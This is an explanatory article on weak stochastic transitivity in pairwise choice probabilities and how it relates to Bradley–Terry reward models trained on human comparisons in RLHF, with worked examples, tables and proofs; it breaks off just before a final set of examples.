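# Weak transitivity in preference learning and in reward models trained on human comparisons

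## Pairwise comparisons, rankings and reward models

Pairwise comparison is a method for measuring preferences in which a person repeatedly chooses the better of two options. A statistical model then turns the choices into one score per option. Psychologists have used this method to scale handwriting and opinions since the 1920s, and developers of language models now use it to train their systems on human judgement. The scores can agree with the choices only if the choices are consistent with one another, and weak transitivity is the least demanding form of that requirement.

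### Choice probability

Suppose a person asks a language model how vaccines work and gets two answers, a short, plain one (A) and a longer, more detailed one (B). She prefers A. A week later, having forgotten her first judgement, she compares them again and prefers B. Over ten such comparisons, she picks A six times. The choice probability p(A,B) is the probability that she chooses A over B, and her ten choices suggest it is about 0.6. If she has to pick one of the two each time, p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1, so p(B,A) is about 0.4. A value of 1/2 means that she is equally likely to choose either answer.

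Reversals like hers are common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of responses to their own queries, and ten of them came back three days later to judge the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases they had first judged "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had first judged "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the remaining cases may be moves to "about the same", which the scale allowed. People who repeat 68% of their choices may still pick their favourite most of the time. Leaving ties aside, a person who chose her favourite with probability 0.8 on every pair, independently each time, would repeat herself in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

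*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) bases a theory of measurement on this unsteadiness. Thurstone held that the impression a specimen makes on an observer fluctuates between occasions, and he assumed that one observer compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. He then extended the theory to a group in which each judge compares each pair once, which he thought safe if the group was not "split in some curious way". So p(A,B) has two possible meanings, and it matters whether it describes one person over many occasions or many people on one occasion.

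A choice frequency also doesn't show why the choices vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. They distinguish this person from an annotator who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it, and from one whose choices depend on the wording or the order of the options on the screen. All three have choice probabilities, and the definitions below do not depend on whether those probabilities count as preferences.

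### Orders on three options

A third answer, C, is friendly but vague. A binary relation on A, B and C either holds or fails for each ordered pair of them. The useful one here is "stands at or above". This relation is complete if, of any two answers, at least one stands at or above the other. Two answers are tied if each stands at or above the other. The relation is transitive if, whenever one answer stands at or above a second and the second stands at or above a third, the first also stands at or above the third.

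A weak order is a complete and transitive relation, or equivalently a ranking that allows ties, such as A first with B and C tied for second. A strict total order is a ranking without ties, such as A first, B second and C third. Three options have six strict total orders and 13 weak orders: the same six, six more in which exactly two options tie, and one in which all three tie.

Choice probabilities produce a relation of this kind. In the majority relation, A stands at or above B when p(A,B) is at least 1/2. The name fits one person as well as a crowd, since A then wins at least half of the judgements, whoever makes them. Some invented numbers show what can happen:

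| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A above B above C, a strict total order |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A above B and C, which tie: a weak order |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A above B, B above C, C above A: no ranking |

The majority relation is always complete, because p(A,B) and p(B,A) sum to 1 and so cannot both be below 1/2. But it need not be transitive. In the last row, the choice probabilities form a cycle, so no ranking of the three answers agrees with all three majorities. Weak transitivity is the assumption that the majority relation is transitive.

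### The Bradley–Terry model

A ranking records which option wins each pair and drops how often it wins. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula in 1952 that keeps both. Give each option a score s. Then

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference s(A) − s(B), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 when the scores are equal. If A scores 0.405 more than B, then exp(−0.405) is about 0.667, and p(A,B) = 1/1.667 = 0.6, as for the person with the vaccine answers. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

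In 1952, Bradley and Terry wrote the model with a positive "worth" for each option and set p(A,B) to A's share of the combined worth of A and B. The score is the logarithm of the worth, so a gap of 0.405 means worths in the ratio 3 to 2. Bradley acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess in 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews several of the arguments that lead to the model and adds another: under plausible constraints, the model scores highest on an explicit measure of simplicity.

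The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models can both be derived from the same assumption. Each time a person looks at an answer, she perceives its score plus a random error, and she picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that this gives the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's if it has a Gaussian one. In practice the choice hardly matters. For example, if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6, the two score gaps under Bradley–Terry are 0.405 each and add up to 0.811, so p(A,C) is 0.692. The simplest version of Thurstone's model gives 0.694.

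This example also shows how much structure the formula assumes the choices have. Three options form three pairs, whose probabilities could in principle be unrelated, but the model has only two free parameters because the third gap is the sum of the other two. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs and only 99 free parameters.

Sometimes the bet pays off. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with data that Otto Dykstra published in 1960. The tasters made 372 comparisons in all and never compared the third variant with the fourth. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, and they imply the probabilities in the last column:

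| Pair | Comparisons | Share won by the first-named | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 against 1 | 54 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 against 1 | 57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 against 4 | 58 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 3 against 4 | 0 | none | 0.62 |

With four numbers, the model reproduces the winner of every pair the tasters judged, comes within a few points of each winning share, and predicts the result for the pair nobody judged. A test of fit gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model here. He adds that it usually fits well in his experience with food and consumer testing. When it doesn't, he says, one or more of the options often have a characteristic that the others lack, which may sway the judges whenever such an option is in the pair.

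### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores in training. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. People compare pairs of behaviours, such as two answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes in a single behaviour and returns a single number. They adjust the model until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its numbers, gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the system that produces the behaviour, to get high numbers from the reward model. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this process up to deep neural networks, on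 Atari games and simulated robots. Developers can now also train on tasks with checkable answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference data remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Reward modelling data differ from taste test data because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. A thousand responses come with about five hundred comparisons, whereas 130 models shared more than 1.7 million on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models. A single choice is not enough to estimate a choice probability, so the reward model computes each score from features of the text. A judgement about one pair then shifts the scores of every response that resembles either member. The choice probabilities in RLHF are therefore mostly inferred rather than observed as frequencies.

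Bradley recommends comparing items in pairs, rather than rating each one from 1 to 10, when no natural measuring scale exists, and the quality of an explanation or a poem is such a case. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially when judging simulated robots. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They were looking at repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so this is an extreme case and little evidence of how often ratings vary this way.

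A second reason concerns the learning rather than the people. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that knew the true reward, and trained one reward model on its comparisons and another on its exact totals. On the simulated robots, the comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards, neither kind of data was consistently better.

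The case for comparisons is thus a matter of degree. The remark about human consistency is based on the researchers' experience, not a count, and the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show that comparisons vary too. Even so, Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, that almost everyone trains on pairwise judgements, reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, and stores any ratings separately.

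Unlike pairwise comparisons, ratings cannot form a cycle. A person who gives A a 7, B a 5 and C a 4 has also ranked the three answers. If she instead compares them two at a time, she makes three separate judgements, and she may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number even when the comparisons it was trained on form a cycle.

Lambert traces the usual justification for that single number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, including completeness and transitivity, then one utility function represents them. Lambert adds that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. But the axioms may be stricter than a reward model needs. The theorem concerns choices between gambles and yields much more than a ranking, whereas Sun and colleagues argue that a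 reward model only has to put the responses in the right order. The Bradley–Terry formula has a much stronger requirement than correct order, since every choice probability must also be right. What must be true of human comparisons for one number per option to represent them therefore depends on whether those numbers have to give only the order or the probabilities as well.

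## What weak transitivity requires

If one score per option only has to give the order, weak transitivity is exactly what the choice probabilities must satisfy. For any three options A, B and C:

if p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A,C) ≥ 1/2.

Weak transitivity requires that if A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C, then A wins at least half of its comparisons with C. Its full name is weak stochastic transitivity, and "stochastic" means the condition concerns probabilities.

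The definition dates from the 1950s, when economists and psychologists were looking for a theory of preference that allowed for people changing their minds. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, begin by observing that people don't always repeat a choice, even when the circumstances seem the same. If preference is a fixed relation, a single reversal contradicts it. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, explains how to avoid this contradiction. He takes the ordinary axiom that "preferred or indifferent to" is transitive and replaces that relation with the majority relation, which gives weak transitivity. He adds that violations "cannot be attributable to inconsistency alone".

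A person's individual answers can form a cycle even when her choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.6 and p(A,C) is 0.692, as in the Bradley–Terry example, and she judges each pair once, independently. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308, or about 0.11. The opposite cycle has the same probability. So her three answers form a cycle about 22% of the time, even though her choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

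The definition applies to three options at a time, but it also implies transitivity for longer chains. If A stands at or above B, B at or above C, and C at or above D, then A stands at or above C, and therefore at or above D. So a cycle of any length in the choice probabilities must contain three options that violate the condition.

Weak transitivity is much harder to satisfy for a large set of options than for a small one. Suppose a coin flip decided which option in each pair had the majority. Three options would satisfy weak transitivity in 6 of the 8 possible outcomes, four options in 24 of 64, and five in 120 of 1,024. For ten options, the chance would be about one in ten million.

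### Other meanings of the phrase

"Weak transitivity" can also refer to the transitivity of weak preference, the economist's term for "at least as good as". This is a condition on a relation and doesn't involve probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity is the same condition applied to the majority relation, as Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. However, "weak" in "weak preference" means that ties are included, while in "weak stochastic transitivity" it marks the mildest of several conditions.

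The phrase could also suggest one of two conditions on strict preference in non-random relations, both weaker than transitivity. In the majority relation, A is strictly preferred to B when p(A,B) is more than 1/2.

- A relation is quasi-transitive if its strict part is transitive: if A stands strictly above B and B strictly above C, then A stands strictly above C. Ties need not be transitive.
- A relation is acyclic, in the sense used here, if its strict part contains no cycle.

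Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, which implies acyclicity. Neither implication works in reverse, as these invented probabilities show:

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Transitive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Quasi-transitive, but not transitive |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Acyclic, but not quasi-transitive |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Cyclic |

Only the first row satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The second resembles psychologist R. Duncan Luce's well-known example about sugar in coffee. A person can't tell 9 grams of sugar from 8, or 8 from 7, but she prefers 9 grams to 7, so her ties are not transitive. This problem can disappear if we define preferences by choice probabilities, because a difference too small to notice may still affect what she picks. If she chose the sweeter cup 51% of the time in each of the close comparisons, there would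 be no ties, and weak transitivity would hold.

The three conditions differ only when there are ties. If no probability is exactly 1/2, then a majority relation without cycles is also transitive.

### The boundary case

The third row of the table seems to satisfy the definition because A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and p(A,C) is 0.5, which is at least 1/2.

But the condition must hold whichever option the chain starts from, and Toyoda starts it from the last one. Since A and C tie, p(C,A) is 1/2, so C stands at or above A, which stands at or above B. Weak transitivity then requires C to stand at or above B, but p(C,B) is only 0.4. So when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, A and C can tie only if both probabilities are exactly 1/2. Otherwise, p(A,C) must be above 1/2.

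Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, define a violation more narrowly, as a cycle of three options in which each beats the next with probability above 1/2. By that definition, the boundary case is not a violation. No finite set of comparisons can distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.5001, so the difference rarely matters when describing data. It does matter for Toyoda's statistical test, which must also control its error rate at the boundary, and for whether matching scores exist. No scores can match the third row, because A would have to score more than B, B more than C, and A the same as C.

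### Scores that carry only order

For a finite set of options, there are scores u such that

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when p(A,B) ≥ 1/2

if and only if weak transitivity holds.

Weak transitivity is necessary for such scores to exist. If they exist, and p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), so p(A,C) is at least 1/2.

To show that weak transitivity is sufficient, assume it holds and let u(A) be the number of options that A stands at or above, including A itself. Take any two options A and B.

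- If p(A,B) ≥ 1/2, weak transitivity puts A at or above every option that B stands at or above. A's count is therefore at least as large as B's.
- If p(A,B) < 1/2, B stands at or above every option that A stands at or above. B also stands at or above itself, which A does not. B's count is therefore larger.

For example, if A beats B and C, and B and C tie, the counts are 3 for A and 2 each for B and C. If the three form a cycle, each item's count includes itself and the one it beats, so all three counts are 2, although no two items tie.

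He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, prove the same result by sorting the options into groups of ties and numbering the groups. Choice researchers usually call this representation the weak utility model and trace it to Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. Tversky notes that transitivity also guarantees an ordinal scale when the options are infinite but countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all finite texts is countable, so this covers anything a language model could write. A robot's possible movements may be uncountable, in which case transitivity alone may not guarantee a scale.

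If the scores may break ties, acyclicity is enough. In the boundary case, scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank the winner above the loser in both decided pairs, but they also rank A above C, which the choices do not support.

These scores show only the order of the items. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.51. The counts are 3, 2 and 1, with equal gaps, and they would stay the same if the two probabilities were swapped. Scores of 300, 2 and 1 would represent the majorities just as well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the probabilities determine every gap between scores.

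To recover the probabilities as well, He and Natenzon have to add a separate positive number s(A,B) for each pair:

p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / s(A,B)),

where F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). They prove that choice probabilities have this form exactly when they satisfy weak transitivity. For 100 options, that means 100 scores and 4,950 values of s. The scores determine who wins each pair, and s then makes the margin as wide or narrow as the data require.

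Oliveira, Zehavi and Davidov (2018), in *Stochastic transitivity*, show that various transitivity conditions can be written without a separate number for each pair. The conditions all take the form p(A,B) = F(μ(A) − μ(B)), where μ is an option's "merit", and weaker conditions correspond to weaker restrictions on F. A difference between two scores is enough even when only weak transitivity holds, because F then doesn't have to increase. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.95 and p(A,C) is 0.51. Give A, B and C merits of 4, 2 and 1. The gaps are then 2, 1 and 3, and F can equal 0.95 at 1 and 2 but only 0.51 at 3. The largest gap in merit goes with the weakest preference, so the size of a gap does little more than identify the pair.

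### Moderate and strong transitivity

Two stricter conditions apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Moderate transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of these probabilities, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. He and Natenzon use slightly stricter versions, which exclude some cases of exact equality. For moderate transitivity, they point out that the two versions could never be told apart with finite data.

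The Bradley–Terry model goes further and determines p(A,C) exactly from p(A,B) and p(B,C). The odds of A beating B are p(A,B) divided by p(B,A), and adding score gaps multiplies the odds. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so p(A,C) is 0.692. If p(B,C) is 0.8 instead, the odds of B beating C are 4, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 4 = 6 and p(A,C) is 6/7, or 0.857.

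| Condition | p(A,C) when the others are 0.6 and 0.6 | p(A,C) when the others are 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | More than 0.5 | More than 0.5 |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 0.6 | At least 0.6 |
| Strong transitivity | At least 0.6 | At least 0.8 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 0.692 | 0.857 |

Each condition in the table implies the ones above it, but not the ones below. Each step up from Bradley–Terry loses a property that a user of scores might have relied on.

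The first assumption to drop is the exact shape of the curve. In a family of models between Bradley–Terry and strong transitivity, p(A,B) is still an increasing function of the score gap, but the function need not be logistic. Thurstone's model with equal, independent errors belongs to this family. The choice of curve made almost no difference at 0.6, but it matters for extreme probabilities. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.95, Bradley–Terry implies that C beats A about once in 362 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 2,000. To describe the family, He and Natenzon use a condition that economists call acyclicity. This condition compares the sizes of choice probabilities and is much stronger than the absence of cycles in a relation.

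Strong transitivity alone doesn't guarantee that gaps are meaningful. Take four options in order from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

- p(1,2) = 0.7, p(2,3) = 0.6 and p(3,4) = 0.6
- p(1,3) = 0.75, p(2,4) = 0.8 and p(1,4) = 0.9

Every chain satisfies strong transitivity, but no set of scores can make these probabilities increase with score gaps. If one did, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both would make the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4, but the probabilities for those two pairs, 0.75 and 0.8, imply the opposite.

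Under strong transitivity, the two scores still determine the probability. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that, if no probability is 0 or 1, strong transitivity holds exactly when p(A,B) is a fixed function of the two scores that increases with A's score and decreases with B's. Two options that tie must then have the same score, and so the same probability of being chosen over any third option.

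Tversky and Russo also ran an experiment whose results break this rule. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which was larger. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity requires these two percentages to be equal. Moderate transitivity holds, since 67% is well above the 50% it requires.

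The cause seems to be that similar things are easier to compare. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made this point in 1958. In Leonard Savage's version, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. If the shop owner adds a bell to the bicycle, the child certainly prefers it to the same bicycle without a bell, but still can't choose between it and the pony. A small improvement can settle a choice between near-copies while barely affecting a choice between two different things. The same could easily happen with written answers. Nearly everyone would prefer the short answer about vaccines to a copy with a spelling mistake, but correcting the mistake may do little for that copy's chances against the long answer.

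He and Natenzon report the same pattern in choices between gambles. Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer adjusted two gambles for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a third gamble that resembled one of the two but was plainly better. The students chose the third gamble 95% of the time over the one it resembled and 78% of the time over the other. The effect also appears in female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

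Moderate transitivity accommodates all of these results. He and Natenzon prove that it holds exactly when

p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)),

where d is a distance between the options. The formula is the one for weak transitivity, except that d must obey the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Similar options are close together, so even a small difference in score produces a lopsided choice.

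Without the triangle inequality, almost any margins are possible. Weak transitivity allows p(A,C) to be 0.51 when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.95. With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and a logistic F, this would require a distance of about 0.34 between B and each of the others, and a distance of 50 between A and C. Moderate transitivity, which He and Natenzon call "arguably more sensible", would require p(A,C) to be at least 0.95.

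They also measure how much predictive power is lost in this last step, from moderate to weak transitivity. When a majority relation ranks the options without ties, the pairs can be listed from the most lopsided to the closest. Weak transitivity allows every possible list. Moderate transitivity allows four of the six lists for three options, less than a quarter of the lists for four options, and less than one in 17 for five. So someone who knows only that weak transitivity holds can infer the winner of an unseen pair from a chain of other comparisons, but learns almost nothing about the margin.

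### Random errors and cycles

Makhijani and Ugander prove that models that add a random error to each option's score, as Bradley–Terry and Thurstone do, never break weak transitivity. The errors can have any distribution, as long as they are independent and share the same distribution. The difference between two such errors is equally likely to favour either option, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, and the scores rank all the options.

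This supports Tversky's remark that inconsistency alone can't explain a violation, but it also shows where the remark needs qualifying. If the errors have different distributions, random variation around fixed scores can produce a cycle in the choice probabilities. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with four dice devised by the statistician Bradley Efron:

| Die | Sides | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
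| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Die A beats die B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A, B and C form a cycle on their own, since C beats A with probability 5/9. An answer that readers usually like but occasionally hate would resemble die A, and an answer they always find adequate would resemble die B.

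Independent errors can only produce cycles of limited strength. Makhijani and Ugander cite Stanisław Trybuła's 1965 result that in a cycle of three options, at least one of the three probabilities must be 0.618 or less. For four options the limit is 2/3, as in Efron's dice, and for longer cycles it rises towards 3/4. Stronger cycles are possible if the errors depend on one another. For example, He and Natenzon get a cycle of three with every probability at 2/3 by drawing one of three complete rankings at random for each comparison.

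In their main result, Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that can represent such cycles has a concave log-likelihood, even if it describes each option by several numbers instead of one. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data. When it is concave, any peak is the highest one, so it is easier to find the parameters that make the data most probable. The log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model is concave in the scores.

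Let f(x,y) be the probability that an option with parameters x beats one with parameters y. If the logarithm of f is concave, three options A, B and C cannot form a cycle. In a cycle, f(A,B), f(B,C) and f(C,A) would all be above 1/2. Let m be the average of the three options' parameters. The pairs (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A) average to (m,m), so by concavity f(m,m) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, and therefore also above 1/2. But an option beats an exact copy of itself half the time, so f(m,m) must be 1/2, which is a contradiction.

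The theorem gives statisticians who fit a separate set of parameters for each option a practical reason to assume weak transitivity. This reason is weaker for reward models because their scores come from a neural network, and even with the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights.

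## How weak transitivity differs from a strict total order

A person who follows a strict total order makes the same choice every time she sees the same pair. If she ranks a plain answer about vaccines (A) above a detailed one (B), and B above a vague one (C), she always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. A single reversal or cycle shows that she doesn't follow such an order. Weak transitivity is much harder to refute, because it restricts only how often she makes each choice.

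### Cycles in single answers

Bradley–Terry probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.692 for A over C satisfy weak transitivity. But if someone with these preferences judges each pair once, her answers form a cycle about 22% of the time and match her majority ranking, A above B above C, only about 25% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.692 = 0.249). So a cycle in the labels doesn't refute weak transitivity.

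An observed cycle is very weak evidence against weak transitivity. Suppose a second person's choice probabilities do form a cycle, with p(A,B) and p(B,C) at 0.6 and p(A,C) at 0.4. If he judges each pair once, his answers form a cycle with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. He is only about 1.26 times as likely as the first person to produce a cycle, and 72% of the time his answers are transitive.

Repetition separates the two people, though slowly. The table gives the probability that the majorities in their recorded answers form a cycle:

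| Comparisons of each pair | Her: weak transitivity holds | Him: weak transitivity fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 11 | 10% | 44% |
| 101 | 0.05% | 94% |

The number of cycles in a larger set of answers is also a poor guide to how far the answers are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with 102 options numbered from 0 to 101. Someone prefers the higher number in every pair except one. If she picks 0 over 2, her answers contain a single three-option cycle: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. If she picks 0 over 101 instead, they contain 100 such cycles, because every number in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, changing one answer restores the ranking. If the exception is 0 over 1, there is no cycle, and her answers form a ranking with 0 and 1 swapped.

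### Ties

A strict total order has no ties, but weak transitivity allows them. Someone who finds A, B and C equally good and picks each option in a pair half the time satisfies weak transitivity.

If an annotator has to choose, her recorded answers won't show that she is indifferent. *Extracting preference relations from data* notes that when a person sees every pair once and must pick an option each time, the answers are complete and free of ties by construction. If she finds three answers equally good and picks at random, her choices form a cycle 25% of the time and what looks like a strict ranking the other 75%. Regenwetter and colleagues think it unrealistic to rule out indifference when people choose between complicated gambles, and the same is probably true of long written answers.

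However, the ties must also be transitive, and those of the coffee drinker in the previous section are not. Suppose she picks at random between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, and between 8 and 9, but always picks 9 grams over 7. Then p(7,8) and p(8,9) are both 1/2, so weak transitivity requires p(7,9) to be at least 1/2, but it is 0. She chooses this way because she likes sugar, and her choices contain no cycle, but they still violate weak transitivity.

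The example comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), which used a much longer chain. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups in which the sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She can't tell any cup from the next, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

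Luce's solution was the semiorder, which gives each option a score and ranks one option above another only if its score is higher by more than a set threshold. Otherwise the two tie. For the coffee drinker who likes sugar, the scores can be grams of sugar and the threshold can be 1.5 grams. The gap between 9 and 7 grams exceeds the threshold, but the other two gaps don't.

Strict preferences in a semiorder are always transitive. If A's score exceeds B's by more than the threshold, and B's exceeds C's by more than the threshold, then A's exceeds C's by more than twice the threshold. Strict preferences therefore can't form a cycle. Ranking the cups by score alone would preserve every strict preference and add only differences that the drinker can't taste. This kind of violation is much less serious for a reward model than a cycle, which no set of scores can match.

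It may also be impossible to detect. Suppose Luce's drinker follows the Bradley–Terry model, with equal gaps in score between neighbouring cups, and picks the first cup over the last 99% of the time. She then picks each cup over its slightly sweeter neighbour 50.3% of the time. So weak transitivity holds, but distinguishing 50.3% from 50% with any confidence would take more than 100,000 comparisons of two neighbouring cups.

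*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) describes how little room weak transitivity leaves for ties. For three options, the three pairwise choice probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. Cutting each side at 1/2 divides the cube into eight smaller ones. Six correspond to the strict total orders and satisfy weak transitivity, and the other two correspond to the cycles. Ties occur only on the boundaries between the smaller cubes, which have no volume. Five options have 541 weak orders, but all except the 120 strict total orders need at least one probability of exactly 1/2.

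In practice, when weak transitivity holds, the majority relation is nearly always a strict total order, though any particular answer may still disagree with it.

### Choice probabilities of 0 and 1

If a person follows a strict total order, all her choice probabilities are 0 or 1, and weak transitivity holds. Conversely, if weak transitivity holds and all the probabilities are 0 or 1, no two options tie, so the majority relation is a strict total order and every answer agrees with it.

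Consistent answers do not guarantee a ranking. Someone who always picks A over B, B over C and C over A never contradicts an earlier answer, but no ranking of the three fits all his choices.

Choices that follow a strict total order without error also satisfy strong transitivity, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the logistic function never reaches 1. A score gap of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99, and a gap of 11.5 gives 0.99999. The model can get arbitrarily close to error-free choice, but only with ever larger score gaps.

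Most people lie between these extremes and can be described as following a strict total order but making mistakes. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C but sometimes picks the lower-ranked option, with a separate error rate for each pair. If all the error rates are below 1/2, the person picks the higher-ranked option more than half the time in every pair, so weak transitivity holds. Conversely, any choice probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity without ties fit this description. For example, if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.9 and p(A,C) is 0.6, the error rates are 10%, 10% and 40%.

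Regenwetter and colleagues accept this description for people who rarely reverse a choice, but find it unsatisfying for people who pick one option close to half the time, which they say is not uncommon. If someone picks A over B 51% of the time, then under this description 49% of her answers are mistakes. It may be more natural to suppose that her preference changes.

### Strict orders drawn at random

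Regenwetter and colleagues propose that a person has a strict total order on every occasion, but not always the same one. In their example, a student offers a professor two places to meet, and she always picks the nearer one. On any given day she can rank the places by distance, but the ranking depends on where she is teaching.

In their model, each answer comes from a strict total order drawn at random, and p(A,B) is the total probability of the orders that put A above B. With three options,

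p(A,B) = P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(CAB),

where P(ABC) is the probability of drawing the order with A first, B second and C third. The six orders can have any probabilities that add up to 1. The model has no errors, so all the variation comes from changes in the order.

These assumptions restrict the choice probabilities. The person puts B above A with probability 1 − p(A,B), and C above B with probability 1 − p(B,C). The probability that she does at least one of these things can't exceed the sum, 2 − p(A,B) − p(B,C). On all other occasions she puts A above B and B above C. Since her order is transitive, she then puts A above C as well. So p(A,C) is at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1, or equivalently:

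p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality because it can be written as p(C,A) ≤ p(C,B) + p(B,A), which has the same form as the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. Here the inequality applies to the choice probabilities themselves, whereas in He and Natenzon's formula for moderate transitivity it applied to a distance between options.

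Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) satisfy weak transitivity, since all three are above 1/2. But they violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is greater than 1. If the professor is nearer to A than to B on 90% of days, and nearer to B than to C on 90% of days, she must be nearer to A than to C on at least 80% of days, so no mixture of strict orders can produce these probabilities. A mixture of strict orders can also violate weak transitivity. For example, a professor who teaches equally often beside each of three places can have a cycle in her choice probabilities even though each day's ranking is transitive.

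The two conditions still agree in most cases. If all values of the three probabilities are equally likely, both conditions hold in 62.5% of cases and both fail in 20.8%. Only weak transitivity holds in 12.5%, and only the triangle inequality holds in 4.2%. Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality the more restrictive condition, and it does hold in fewer cases (two thirds, compared with three quarters for weak transitivity), but neither condition implies the other.

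These test cases show how the notions differ:

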